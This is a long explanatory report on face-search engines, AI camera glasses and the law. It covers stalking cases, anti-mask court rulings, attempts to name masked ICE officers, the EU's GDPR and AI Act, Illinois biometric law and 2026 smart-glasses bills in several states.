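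Some victims find out who harassed them without AI. IntelTechniques' *Uncovering a Stalker with Breach Data* (2022) describes a woman who received threatening texts, numerous emails and two parcels over many months in 2019. She moved to a home that nobody could trace to her, but still did not know who was responsible. An investigator eventually identified the harasser through a data breach, like the one that exposed Tea's users, at a website that sends such messages for a fee.

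### Who needs the whole web?

Most of the benefits do not require software that can name any passer-by.

| Use | What the software has to search |
|---|---|
| A blind person or someone with prosopagnosia recognising friends | The user's own contacts |
| A person with memory loss remembering new acquaintances | Contacts, plus people who agree to join them |
| Checking whether a profile picture is stolen | Copies of the picture, with no face recognition |
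| Finding sexual pictures of yourself that someone posted | The open web, but only for your own face |
| Checking a date who may have given a false name | The open web, for someone else's face |
| Identifying an attacker or a war criminal | The open web, for someone else's face |

The evidence of benefit is strongest for people who cannot recognise their friends, and they only need a device that searches the faces of people they know. This does little harm to bystanders if the device deletes the faces it doesn't recognise.

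The software engineer Cher Scarlett tried the face search engine PimEyes with pictures of her mother and daughter to see whether it would confuse them with her, and her experiments brought back a painful part of her past (Metz, in *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten*). Finding unwanted pictures is the first step towards getting them removed. But until they are gone, any acquaintance with a photograph of her could find them too, because PimEyes relies on its users' word that they are searching for themselves.

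The last two rows show a conflict. Women stand to gain most from checking dates, but they also appear in nearly all the pictures that DeVera saw men submitting for searches. A service open to everyone cannot offer women that protection without also exposing them to those searches. Journalists are a much smaller group, and an editor can ask them why they want a name, so a service could keep much of the benefit of identifying war criminals without selling the same search to the public. It is harder to separate people vetting dates from people who would misuse the search, because a frightened woman and a jealous man would both say they were worried about their safety.

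### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The number of recorded cases doesn't show how common the harm is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 315* records the whole FindFace campaign as one incident with one report, although it affected an unknown number of women and their families. A single TikTok account that upset a few people was the subject of at least two articles.

A harmful search becomes public only if the victim notices that somebody has found her, learns how he did it and tells someone, and a reporter then decides to cover it. Suppose men run 10,000 harmful searches. If one victim in ten notices, one in five of those learns how she was found, one in five of those reports it, and the press covers one report in ten, four stories will appear. If the rate at each step were one in two, 64 harmful searches would produce the same four stories. The woman on the train would probably not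 learn how she was found, because a man who turned up at her door would be unlikely to tell her which website he had used.

News coverage also distorts the mix of known cases. "AI" in a headline attracts readers, so a stalker who makes fake nudes may get more coverage than one who buys an address for 95 cents. That would make AI look more important in stalking than it is. Coverage would also miss face searches that the victim never learns about, even when they lead to an unexplained visit.

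Companies' own counts include only the misuse they detect. In 2023 Gobronidze told NPR that the site's systems had intercepted a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searching for children, and that critics had exaggerated the problem. But a man's single search for a woman, using her holiday picture, looks much the same whether he is a stranger or her husband searching with her permission.

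The benefits are just as hard to count. A woman who looks a man up and cancels their date never learns whether he would have hurt her, and newspapers don't report it when an assistant helps a blind person greet a friend by name. A search company could produce better figures than any newspaper by taking a random sample of its searches and asking the users to show that the faces they searched for were their own.

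## What do disputes over covered faces show about being seen in public?

People can cover their faces to avoid being found by a face search, but some places have anti-mask laws that forbid this in public, either generally or in some circumstances. People who challenged these laws have asked courts to decide whether strangers owe one another a visible face. The leading rulings date from 2004 to 2018, before most passers-by could look up a stranger by face, and the judges had in mind a face that strangers could see but usually could not put a name to.

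### A law against hiding your face

A French law that forbids people to conceal their faces in public places came into force on 11 April 2011. Offenders face a fine of up to €150, a compulsory citizenship course, or both. On the same day, a French Muslim woman complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. She sometimes wore a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible, or a burqa, which has a mesh over the face.

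In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a Muslim woman challenging France's ban on covering the face in public told the European Court of Human Rights that nobody in her family had pressed her to wear the burqa and niqab. She said she might leave the veil off to see a doctor or meet friends, and she agreed to show her face at banks, airports and identity checks. Otherwise, she wanted to choose when to wear it. The Court let her keep her name secret, so the case is known by initials.

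The French government argued that the law served public safety, because the authorities need to identify people. It also argued that the law protected the basic values of a democratic society: equality between men and women, human dignity, and the minimum requirements of life in society, or "living together".

The judges rejected the arguments from equality and dignity. They held that a state may punish people who force women to cover their faces, but it cannot use equality to ban something that women themselves defend as their right. They saw no evidence that women wore the veil to show contempt for the people they met. They accepted public safety as a proper aim but found a blanket ban excessive unless there was a general threat. France could instead require people to show their faces where there was a particular risk or a suspicion of identity fraud.

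The government's remaining argument was "living together". It said the face expresses a person's individuality and shared humanity more than any other part of the body, so covering it breaks the social tie. The judges accepted that people in shared places might not want practices that threaten "the possibility of open interpersonal relationships". But they called the notion of living together flexible and open to abuse, acknowledged that the ban could isolate the women it affected, and noted that only about 1,900 women wore the full veil in a country of some 65 million. Still, they found no consensus among European states, treated the matter as a "choice of society" that France could make for itself, and held by fifteen votes to two that there was no violation.

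Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog about the Court, asked what would then stop a government from clearing Roma people off the streets because the majority did not like dealing with them. Rules against ethnic discrimination probably would stop it. But "living together" by itself gives a minority little protection if the majority decides what living together requires.

### The right to be an outsider

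Angelika Nussberger and Helena Jäderblom, the two dissenting judges, thought the majority had sacrificed a woman's concrete rights to an abstraction. They argued that nobody has a right to make contact with other people in public against their will, because those people would then have a duty to respond. In their view, respect for private life includes a right not to communicate, which they called "the right to be an outsider". They agreed that the face matters in human contact but denied that contact is impossible without it, and pointed to skiers, motorcyclists in helmets and people in carnival costumes. People can also exchange the brief glance of civil inattention when only their eyes are visible.

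The dissenters added that the average person would seldom meet a veiled woman. If the 1,900 had been spread evenly across France and gone out as often as everyone else, someone who passed 100 strangers a day would have met one about once a year. Belgium, which had passed a similar law, supported France. Its government told the Court that the right to isolation had limits, and that nobody could claim the power to decide when to uncover their face in public.

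In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sided with the dissenters. A French court had fined Sonia Yaker twice for wearing a niqab. The government said the second fine was for refusing to take it off at the security check of the court due to rule on her first offence. According to the Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2018), France argued that showing one's face signals "readiness to be identified as an individual by the other party". It also argued that an uncovered face does not unfairly hide a person's frame of mind, and so provides the minimum trust people need to live together.

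The Committee called the concept of living together "very vague and abstract". France had not said whose rights a covered face infringes, and the Covenant contains no right to interact with any individual in public. The Committee also found the law inconsistent because it exempts coverings worn for health, work, sport, and artistic or traditional events. By February 2014 police had carried out 1,111 checks under the law, the vast majority on women in full veils. The Committee concluded that France had violated Yaker's freedom of religion and discriminated against her on grounds of gender and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee (2018) reached the same result in Miriana Hebbadj's companion case.

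The experts disagreed about the veil. Yadh Ben Achour, who dissented, thought the danger to public safety was obvious because terrorists had disguised themselves in niqabs, and he considered the garment degrading to women. Five members who voted against France also thought the veil has allowed men to subjugate women, but they believed the government should have tried education and narrower rules first.

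The UN Human Rights Committee cannot enforce its views. In its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of France* (2024), it complained that France had still not given Yaker or Hebbadj an effective remedy.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a rough test of the argument about living together. In 2020 France required masks on public transport while keeping its ban on face coverings, relying on the ban's health exemption. For months, strangers shared railway carriages with half their faces hidden. Many disliked it, and expressions were harder to read, but people went on dealing with each other, much as the dissenters had said they could.

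### Robes, hoods and masks

Many American states passed anti-mask laws in the middle of the twentieth century against the Ku Klux Klan, whose members hid their faces while they terrorised Black people. Georgia's highest court upheld the state's law in 1990, after police arrested a man who had worn a Klan mask in a town square. The judges wrote that the face "betrays not only identity, but also human frailty." They thought a masked figure became less frightening once people could see that he was a man.

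New York's mask law was older than the Klan. In the 1840s, tenant farmers fighting their landlords over rent in the Hudson Valley put on calico gowns and leather masks to drive away officials who came to serve legal papers or seize property. Three people died, including a sheriff. Governor Silas Wright complained that after a crime the attackers took off their disguises and "even eye witnesses upon the spot" might not be able to identify them. The legislature banned such disguises in 1845. A later version made it an offence for masked people to gather in public, except at a masquerade party or similar entertainment.

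In 1999 a Klan group asked the police for permission to rally in masks on the steps of a Manhattan courthouse. The police refused, and seventeen members rallied in robes and hoods with their faces bare. The group sued and won in a lower court, where the judge accepted that members had good reason to fear reprisals if people recognised them.

In *Church of the American Knights of the Ku Klux Klan v. Kerik* (2004), three judges of the Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision. They held that the mask conveyed nothing that the robe and hood did not, so banning it did not restrict the group's message. The US Supreme Court had protected anonymity in earlier cases, but those concerned names. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a Black civil-rights organisation. It struck down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets in 1995, and in 1999 a Colorado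 rule requiring people collecting petition signatures to wear name badges. It had never recognised "a right to conceal one's appearance in a public demonstration", and the appeals judges declined to create one. Even if the law kept some members away from rallies, they wrote, the constitutional right to free speech does not guarantee ideal conditions for speaking.

Colb (2004), in *The Ku Klux Klan Versus the NYPD*, called the decision flawed. She also explained that when the Supreme Court declined to review it that December, the ruling stood but did not become national law.

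The judges' distinction between faces and names was already a little blurred. Klan members testified that those who went unmasked were people everybody already knew. The others wanted masks because a neighbour or employer might recognise them, and anyone who knew them could name them from a bare face. The exposure was limited because most onlookers, and most people who saw the pictures in the newspaper, did not know them.

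### A face that works as a name badge

The law professor Michael Froomkin predicted in a 2004 blog post, *Privacy and Anonymity Take a Blow from the Second Circuit*, that the Klan ruling could cause trouble in a world of "inescapable facial recognition".

In the Colorado badge case, the people collecting signatures stood in front of voters with their faces uncovered, and the Supreme Court still protected their names. In 2002, in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses who preached from door to door, the Court confirmed that people who let others see them had not given up their interest in anonymity. If a stranger can photograph a demonstrator and have a name within minutes, a state that forbids masks comes close to making demonstrators wear name badges. The comparison isn't exact, because a badge gives everybody the right name, whereas a face search finds only people who have pictures online and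 sometimes returns the wrong person.

A defender of the ruling can reply that the state only requires people to show their faces, and that private individuals identify them. Alabama made a similar argument in 1958, when NAACP members feared that employers would sack them and neighbours would attack them. The Supreme Court answered that the private reprisals would follow from the state's order, so the state could not disclaim responsibility for them. A better defence comes from another part of the 2004 decision, where the appeals judges held that a general law about conduct does not violate free speech merely because it makes some people more reluctant to speak. That reasoning does not depend on how much a face reveals, so a court could accept that a face now reveals a name and still uphold the ban.

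AI assistants change the French argument about openness more. When the government introduced its bill, it complained that a woman who covers her face treats the people around her as "individuals from whom one must be protected". In 2010 that was insulting to the other passengers in a railway carriage, but it is less insulting if any of them might be able to find her address from her face. Two people who exchange glances are also no longer on equal terms if one of them is wearing camera glasses. If people grow warier because strangers can identify them by their faces, forcing them to uncover could reduce the openness that the Court wanted to protect.

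France could answer that it should stop the searches and keep faces visible, but the fairness of the ban would then depend on how well the state stopped them. In 2014 the judges weighed what women lost by giving up a religious garment, and today they would also have to consider what a woman loses when any passer-by can identify her.

If S.A.S. had attended her own hearing in November 2013, French law would have required her to uncover her face in the streets of Strasbourg, where the Court sits. At the time, a photographer outside would have had a picture of an unknown young woman. Anyone who ran that picture through a face search now might find the name that the Court had agreed to keep secret.

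The public safety argument is less affected. The judges rejected a blanket ban because a duty to uncover the face when necessary would be enough. It still would be, although a government could now argue that bare faces help police trace offenders from video afterwards. The duty to uncover does carry a new risk, though. Both the European judges and the UN Committee assumed that a woman who lifts her veil for an official shows her face only to that official and perhaps a few people nearby. If one of them is recording, she may have shown it to everyone who can search the picture. Officials could easily avoid this by checking faces behind a screen.

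The dissenters' right to be an outsider holds up best, but it does little for the woman on the train, who does not want to wear a veil. She wants to sit there with her face bare and remain a stranger. If she could get anonymity only by wearing a mask, she would have to put up with heat, stares and suspicion because of other people's searches.

### Health, disability and the reason for a mask

New York repealed its old mask ban in 2020. The state was then ordering people to wear masks against COVID-19, and the ban, taken literally, could have made it an offense for a group of people to obey. But the repeal did not overturn the ruling on the Klan's masks, which still guides federal courts in New York.

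Four years later Nassau County, on Long Island, passed a new ban on wearing masks to hide one's identity in public, after masked protesters had appeared at demonstrations over the war in Gaza. Violating it is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. The law exempts masks worn for health or safety, for religious or cultural reasons, or to celebrate a holiday. Disability Rights New York, a legal advocacy group, sued on behalf of people with disabilities who wear masks. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the law harmed them, given the health exemption.

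The exemption protects wearers only if a police officer believes them. A mask worn against infection looks the same as a mask worn against cameras, so the wearer may have to tell an officer about an immune disorder to keep it on. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could perhaps claim the exemption for safety, but she would have to tell the officer about him. A person who wears a mask only so that strangers can't look her up is doing what the county forbids, because she is hiding her identity.

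North Carolina's law, from the same year, lets people wear medical masks to prevent the spread of disease. It also lets a property's owner or occupier, such as a shopkeeper, ask a wearer to lift the mask briefly for identification. This power was small when a shopkeeper could only compare the face with people he remembered, but a camera linked to a search engine makes it much larger.

### Naming masked officers

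In 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wore masks during arrests. Officials said the masks protected them from doxxing, the publication of a person's identity or address against their wishes. Activists set out to name them anyway. Dominick Skinner, who runs a project called ICE List from the Netherlands, told Politico that summer that his group had identified at least 20 masked officers. By his account, volunteers used AI to generate a picture of the whole face, ran it through search services such as PimEyes, and checked the results. He said the method worked when at least 35 per cent of the face was visible.

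Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to PimEyes in 2025 about the use of its search engine against immigration officers. She had also introduced a bill to make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation.

Independent tests make Skinner's figure plausible for some pictures. In 2020 NIST, the US standards institute, drew masks digitally onto photographs and had programs compare each one with an uncovered picture of the same person. It set the programs to wrongly match no more than one in 100,000 pairs of pictures of different people. The most accurate programs failed to match about 0.3 per cent of uncovered faces, and about 5 per cent when the mask hid roughly 70 per cent of the face. Many otherwise competitive programs failed on 20 to 50 per cent of the masked faces. When NIST tested newer programs later that year, some made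 far fewer errors.

Identifying an officer this way is much harder than NIST's test. The programs NIST tested compared two pictures at a time, and the photographs were better than most footage of an arrest, in which an officer may also be wearing a cap and sunglasses. A search of billions of pictures brings up many lookalikes. The AI-generated picture doesn't help as much as it seems to, because the model has to guess the chin from the eyes and forehead. If it guesses badly, the search engine will look for people with the wrong chin.

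In January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, people online shared AI-generated pictures that supposedly showed the officer without his mask. A wrong name spread with the pictures, and people with that name received abuse. A mask may therefore protect the officer who wears it but make others more likely to be blamed.

### California's attempt

In 2025 California passed one law that banned face masks for officers, including federal ones, and another that required visible identification. The Trump administration said it would not comply because the laws could lead to harassment and violence against its agents. In February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder, of the federal court in Los Angeles, suspended the mask ban for federal officers but left the identification rule in place. An appeals court blocked that rule too in October, according to *CA can’t prosecute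 ICE agents who don’t wear visible badges* (Bilyk, 2026).

Velie (2026) reports in *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents* that in mid-November Snyder permanently barred the state from enforcing either law against federal agents. So as of early December 2026, California cannot make immigration officers show their faces or wear identification.

The dispute was about how far a state may regulate the federal government. It did not settle whether officers have a duty to show the public their faces, and the objection to state interference would not stop Congress from imposing such a rule.

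### Does a visible face build trust?

Arrests by masked officers are the strongest argument for uncovered faces. A bystander cannot easily tell a masked officer from a kidnapper in similar clothes, and someone officers have mistreated needs some way to show which of them did it. In these cases, being able to see officers' faces does help hold them accountable.

A complaint against a police officer only has to identify the right officer, and a number on the uniform can do that. An employer or a court can look up the number, but a passer-by cannot use it to find out where the officer's children go to school. A bare face used to work in much the same way, because a witness could pick an officer out of photographs but a hostile stranger could not easily find the officer's home. Now that a face can lead to a home address, a clearly visible number is a better way to hold officers to account, if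 somebody independent investigates complaints. Where nobody does, people who have seen an abuse have a stronger case for finding the officer's name themselves.

Officials who defend the masks now share the Klansmen's concern from 1999 that a face can be linked to a name. After the November ruling, Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, said that states may not "place federal officers and their families at risk". If an uncovered face puts an officer's family at risk, it can do the same to the woman on the train. The officer probably has more enemies than she does, but he also carries a weapon and can detain people, so the public has more reason to want to know who he is. Officers can also use face recognition themselves. 404 Media reported in 2025 that ICE had an app, Mobile Fortify, that could identify people when an officer pointed a phone at them.

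Between private people, the argument that exposure builds trust is a reason to show faces in public, but not to identify strangers. France wanted strangers to be able to see one another's frame of mind. A passenger can see that the woman opposite is tired, amused or alarmed without knowing her name, and learning it would not help him read her expression. Someone who wants strangers to be open with each other and someone who wants to be left alone could therefore accept the same rule, that people in public normally show their faces and others do not look them up.

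Under that rule a Klansman would have to take off his mask, and the police would be responsible for finding out his name if he broke the law. Religious dress and medical masks would still need exceptions. The rule would also be much harder to enforce than a mask ban, because police can see a mask but not a search.

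## What does the law allow one private person to find out about another?

Most of the law on looking up strangers deals with cameras, sound recordings and companies' databases. Suppose the man in the camera glasses photographs the woman on the train and uploads her face to PimEyes. His assistant reads the pages in the results, and he saves her name, her employer and the date. He tells nobody. The man, the company that made his glasses and the search service have different legal duties, and in most places his are the lightest.

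### The household exemption

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to use the information is the "controller" and needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent. The household exemption excludes purely personal or household uses, such as keeping an address book. If the exemption covers the man's search, he has no obligations to the woman under the GDPR.

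The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, had put up web pages about herself and 18 parish colleagues, and mentioned that one of them had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that the exemption did not cover her because anyone on the internet could read the pages. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. The camera also filmed the footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped the police find two suspects, one of whom complained. The Court held that filming even part of a public space was not a purely personal activity, although protecting his family could still give the owner a legal ground for filming.

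The man on the train has published nothing, so *Lindqvist* does not apply to him. *Ryneš* might, because he filmed in a public place. Hamburg's data-protection authority took that view of Meta's glasses in a September 2026 report. It compared a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to somebody with a body camera, not to a grandparent filming a birthday party (PPC Land, 2026). It treated the wearer as a controller, separately from Meta. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports that wearers will "generally" not be allowed to record anyone beyond close family and friends.

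The German law firm Noerr disagrees in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. It points out that *Ryneš* was about a fixed camera that filmed continuously, and that the exemption's wording refers to a person's purpose, not their location. A holiday picture has the same purpose whether it is taken with a phone or glasses. Noerr also cites the Swedish regulator, which treats the glasses much like mobile phones and considers the GDPR relevant once a user shares recordings widely. Latvia's regulator says that filming in public with them is not prohibited.

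Noerr wants the exemption to reflect what society now accepts as private use, but that test may not help wearers much. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a representative survey in which 43 per cent of people aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76 per cent did not want other people's glasses to record them. Noerr also regards targeted recordings of individuals as socially unacceptable whatever the device. Photographing one woman to find out who she is sounds like a targeted recording, so the man might lose the exemption even on the more generous reading. No EU court seems to have ruled on a private face search.

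### What he would owe her

If the GDPR applies to the man, he has probably broken it several times. He did not ask the woman for consent. He could claim a "legitimate interest", but a court would weigh his curiosity against her rights and what she could reasonably expect. The Hamburg authority thought this balance would favour the bystander in most everyday situations, unless the wearer took extra steps to make people aware of the recording. It made a cautious exception for visually impaired people, who may need the glasses to find their way or take part in social life. Their cane or guide dog also often makes them recognisable as users.

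A stricter rule applies to face searches. The GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify a person unless, for example, the person has explicitly consented or has "manifestly" made the data public. Biometric data includes a face template computed to identify someone, but not an ordinary photograph. The woman did not make a template public by appearing in someone else's pictures of a charity run. The Hamburg authority concluded that this rule would bind both Meta and the wearer if the glasses recognised faces. Its investigators found database tables with names such as "face_group" in Meta's app, but the tables were empty.

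The man would also have to tell her what he was doing. In a 2025 case about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority, the Court of Justice held that people must learn who is filming them, and why, at the moment of filming. When a controller gets information from another source, such as the web pages PimEyes found, the GDPR generally requires a notice within a month. So he would have to tell her on the train that he was filming her and why, then write to her to say that he had found out where she worked. She could then demand a copy of what he had and, in most cases, its deletion.

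Hardly anyone who looks up a stranger in secret will send that letter. Without it, the woman has no reason to complain, and a regulator has no reason to ask what is on the man's phone. Even if the Hamburg authority is right about the law, it would mostly catch people who publish what they find or whose searches are discovered some other way.

### The search service

A company that sells face searches cannot claim the household exemption. Clearview AI, an American company that sells them mainly to police forces, built its database by copying pictures from the web. France, Greece and Italy each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority said that organisations using the service would also be breaking the law. Clearview disputes that European law applies to it, which makes the fines hard to collect.

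Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. PimEyes was still advertising its service 20 months after the ban took effect, and no authority appears to have decided whether the ban covers it. The company's claim that it uses no biometric identifiers would also matter to that decision. The British and German inquiries into PimEyes have not led to a penalty.

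The AI Act's ban would not end face search, because it covers only certain ways of building a gallery of faces. Meta could build one from the faces its customers' glasses capture in the street, which come from neither the internet nor a security camera. The ban would probably not apply to that gallery, but the GDPR would if Meta handled the data.

The Act also places no duties on the man, because its duties for users do not apply to people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional activity. A European business that bought face searches to check on its customers would have to follow both the Act and the GDPR, while a customer who ran the same search on a shop assistant would have no duties under the Act and could argue for an exemption under the GDPR.

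### Two cases against the glasses

In August 2026 HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains, which make or sell the glasses. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer model and a rule that such glasses must be easy to tell from ordinary ones.

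The complaint relies on a law against selling communications devices meant for filming people unnoticed, according to trend.at's *Strafanzeige gegen Meta in Deutschland wegen KI-Brillen* (2026). Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces that law, used the law's predecessor in 2017 to ban My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. But in August the agency said that people may own, import and sell the glasses if the recording function is clearly visible, for example through a light, and that it had opened no investigation. By the end of that month it saw no basis for a ban because people could see the light, while Hamburg's commissioner disagreed, according to Nicolaus's *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (2026). The complaint may therefore depend on how well the light works, which the next section covers.

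The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica in a Berlin court on 24 November and said it planned similar action against Meta. *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (Geo News, 2026) reports vzbv's argument that the companies do not properly tell buyers that using the glasses could breach the GDPR. If the court agrees, buyers would at least learn that they might be controllers under the GDPR, and the maker could be held responsible for a risk that otherwise falls on its customers.

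Neither case is about identification. If HateAid wins, secret filming with these glasses would become harder, but the man could still photograph the woman with his phone while pretending to read, and upload the picture to the same service. The Hamburg authority concluded that he loses the household exemption altogether, and shares responsibility with Meta, if he leaves on the glasses' setting that lets Meta train its AI on his use of the assistant, because the woman's data then goes to Meta for its own purposes. The setting is on by default, so many wearers may be in this position without knowing it. By the same reasoning, he could lose the exemption by uploading her face to a search service that kept the picture for its own use.

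### Photographs and sound in the United States

American law has no general rule against photographing a stranger in a public place. People can sue for "intrusion upon seclusion", but normally only if someone intruded on something private, such as a bedroom or a bank account. Several federal appeals courts have held that the Constitution protects people who film the police in public. In 2011 the Supreme Court described the creation and sharing of information as speech, which makes a ban on gathering facts about people harder to defend.

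In a 1970 case that resembles the man's search, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused General Motors, whose cars he had criticised, of having people question his acquaintances, follow him and tap his telephone. New York's highest court, applying the law of Washington, D.C., found that the questioning did not invade his privacy, because Nader had already let those people know the facts they passed on. But it thought that following him could, for instance if someone came close enough in a bank to see what notes he was withdrawing. On that reasoning, an assistant that reads public pages about the woman does not invade her privacy, but glasses that zoom in on her phone screen might.

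The rules for recording sound are stricter. Federal law lets a person record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the one recording. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, though most protect only conversations that people reasonably expect to be private. Massachusetts is stricter and can punish secret recording even in a public place. The Harvard students built I-XRAY in Massachusetts, but it didn't need to record sound.

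A federal class action accuses Meta of advertising its glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while letting human reviewers see footage that customers shared with its AI. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs added bystanders as a separate group in September 2026. If the bystanders succeed, the result could matter to the woman on the train, even though she has never bought a Meta product. But their claim concerns what Meta did with the recordings and would not make the man liable for looking her up.

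### Illinois and the face template

Illinois comes closest to regulating the search itself. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private entity to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law counts individuals as private entities, so it has no household exemption like Europe's.

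The Act still may not apply to the man, because it excludes photographs and he uploads only a photograph. PimEyes does the face comparison and sends him links, so he may never obtain a face scan himself. If his own phone turned her face into a template, as phones would have done in Meta's unreleased NameTag system, he would probably be the one collecting it, and Meta might escape liability. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed claims over the fingerprint and face scans that unlock Apple's devices, because the scans stayed on the customers' own devices and under their control. Processing faces on the phone keeps the data from the company, but it can also shift the legal risk to the wearer. Nobody seems to have used the Act to sue an individual for looking up a stranger.

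Companies face more legal risk than individuals do. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over tagging people in photographs. To settle another Illinois case, Clearview agreed in 2022 not to sell access to its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. That settlement closed one of the largest face databases to people like the man on the train, but it did not bind PimEyes.

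Texas and Washington also have separate biometric laws, and more than 20 states give biometric data extra protection in their general privacy laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*. The Texas and Washington laws cover commercial uses, and the general laws apply to businesses, not to people acting for themselves. State legislatures are considering a new exemption, which has reopened the debate over what counts as biometric data.

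### When a search becomes a crime

Criminal law applies to what the man does next. American federal stalking law requires an intention to harass, intimidate or do something similar, and a course of conduct of at least two acts that causes fear of serious harm, or causes or is likely to cause distress. One search that the woman never hears about meets none of these conditions. A hundred searches of her name might be evidence of obsession, but there may be nothing to prosecute unless he acts on it.

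Doxxing laws apply only once someone publishes personal details. Under an Illinois law that took effect in 2024, victims can sue someone who publishes their details without consent, but they must show, among other things, that the publisher intended harm or recklessly ignored the risk of it. Someone who names the woman under a video for entertainment, like the TikTok user described earlier, could say they intended no harm.

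These thresholds are useful because they keep police out of a great deal of innocent curiosity. But they also mean that when a man searches for his former partner's new address, the law applies only after he has found it, and she needs protection before he makes a second visit.

| Step | European Union | Most American states |
|---|---|---|
| He photographs her on the train | Unlawful if the GDPR applies to him, which is disputed | Legal |
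| He uploads her face to a search service | Same dispute for him; the service needs a legal ground | Legal for him; biometric laws in a few states bind the service |
| His assistant reads the results and builds a profile | Same dispute | Legal |
| He saves her name and the date on his phone | Same dispute | Legal |
| He posts her name | The GDPR applies | Usually legal unless he means or risks harm |
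| He keeps turning up at her home | Stalking laws | Stalking laws |

In most American states, he can take the first four steps without breaking a law. In the EU, the legality of all four depends on one disputed exemption, and even a clear ruling against him would be hard to enforce because nobody else sees his phone.

### The measures of 2026

At least ten states considered bills in 2026 that mentioned smart glasses or AI glasses, according to LexisNexis, which tracks state legislation. Most of the bills, including one that became law in Utah, aim to keep the glasses out of schools. Louisiana, Pennsylvania and California tried to protect bystanders more generally.

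Louisiana passed a law that requires smart-glasses users, with some exceptions, to tell people in direct conversation with them that they are recording or transcribing (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). Lawmakers introduced the bill after men had secretly filmed women and posted the conversations for others to mock. The version the state House passed covered conversations in which people reasonably expect privacy, and it let victims sue for damages. It made exceptions for people gathering evidence for a court case, recording officials at work in public, or recording in their own homes. The Louisiana Press Association still objected that it could hinder reporting.

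The law would not help the woman on the train, because the man never speaks to her. If he did, he might have to tell her about the recording, but not that he had already looked up her name.

Pennsylvania's bill is the only one of the three to address identification. Joe Ciresi, who chairs the state House's technology committee, introduced it in June. According to *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*, it would require a visible sign that glasses are recording, forbid users to disable that sign, and make shops explain the state's recording laws to buyers. Ciresi named real-time face recognition as one of the dangers, but the announcement did not list a ban on it. Sataua reports that a bill a House committee advanced in October would prohibit devices from using a non-user's biometric data to identify that person. The committee may have added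 the clause, or the June announcement may have left it out.

The clause, as Sataua describes it, would be too broad because a blind man's friend is also a non-user. Unless the bill makes an exception, it would forbid contacts-only recognition, which has the best evidence of benefit. The clause would also be too narrow because it covers only what the device does, so the man could take the picture with his glasses and run the search on a laptop. Pennsylvania bills lapse if they have not become law by the end of November in an even-numbered year. Unless both chambers passed this one within weeks of the committee vote, its supporters will have to start again in 2027.

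California's SB 1130 got further. From 2028, wearable devices sold in the state would have needed a light, sound or other signal that a reasonable person nearby would notice during recording. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the signal, or to record people without explicit consent in places of business where they reasonably expect privacy. Offenders would have faced up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,500, or both. The bill exempted some uses of assistive technology by people with disabilities.

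Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. He agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but objected that the bill could cause confusion by covering smartwatches and other everyday devices, and that it duplicated existing privacy laws. His office would not tell *Fortune* whether he would support a narrower version. A new bill could meet the smartwatch objection by defining the devices more tightly. The duplication objection is harder to judge, because California already punishes secret recording of confidential conversations but does not require a device to warn people that it is filming. If Newsom had signed the bill, the man would have had to wear glasses with a better signal, but he could still have looked the woman up.

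### Australia's different route

*Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) includes Australia among the countries acting against smart glasses. Australia's main privacy statute, like the GDPR, does not cover people acting in a personal capacity. But since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue anyone, including a private individual, who seriously invades their privacy by intruding on their seclusion or misusing information about them. Collecting the information can itself count as misuse. The person suing must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless and that they could reasonably expect privacy, and a court can consider the technology used.

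Of the laws here, this one comes closest to covering everything the man did, because it does not depend on a camera, a sound recording or a face template. It is doubtful that one search of public pages would count as serious. A file of a woman's movements over a year is a stronger case, but she would have to know about the file before she could sue.

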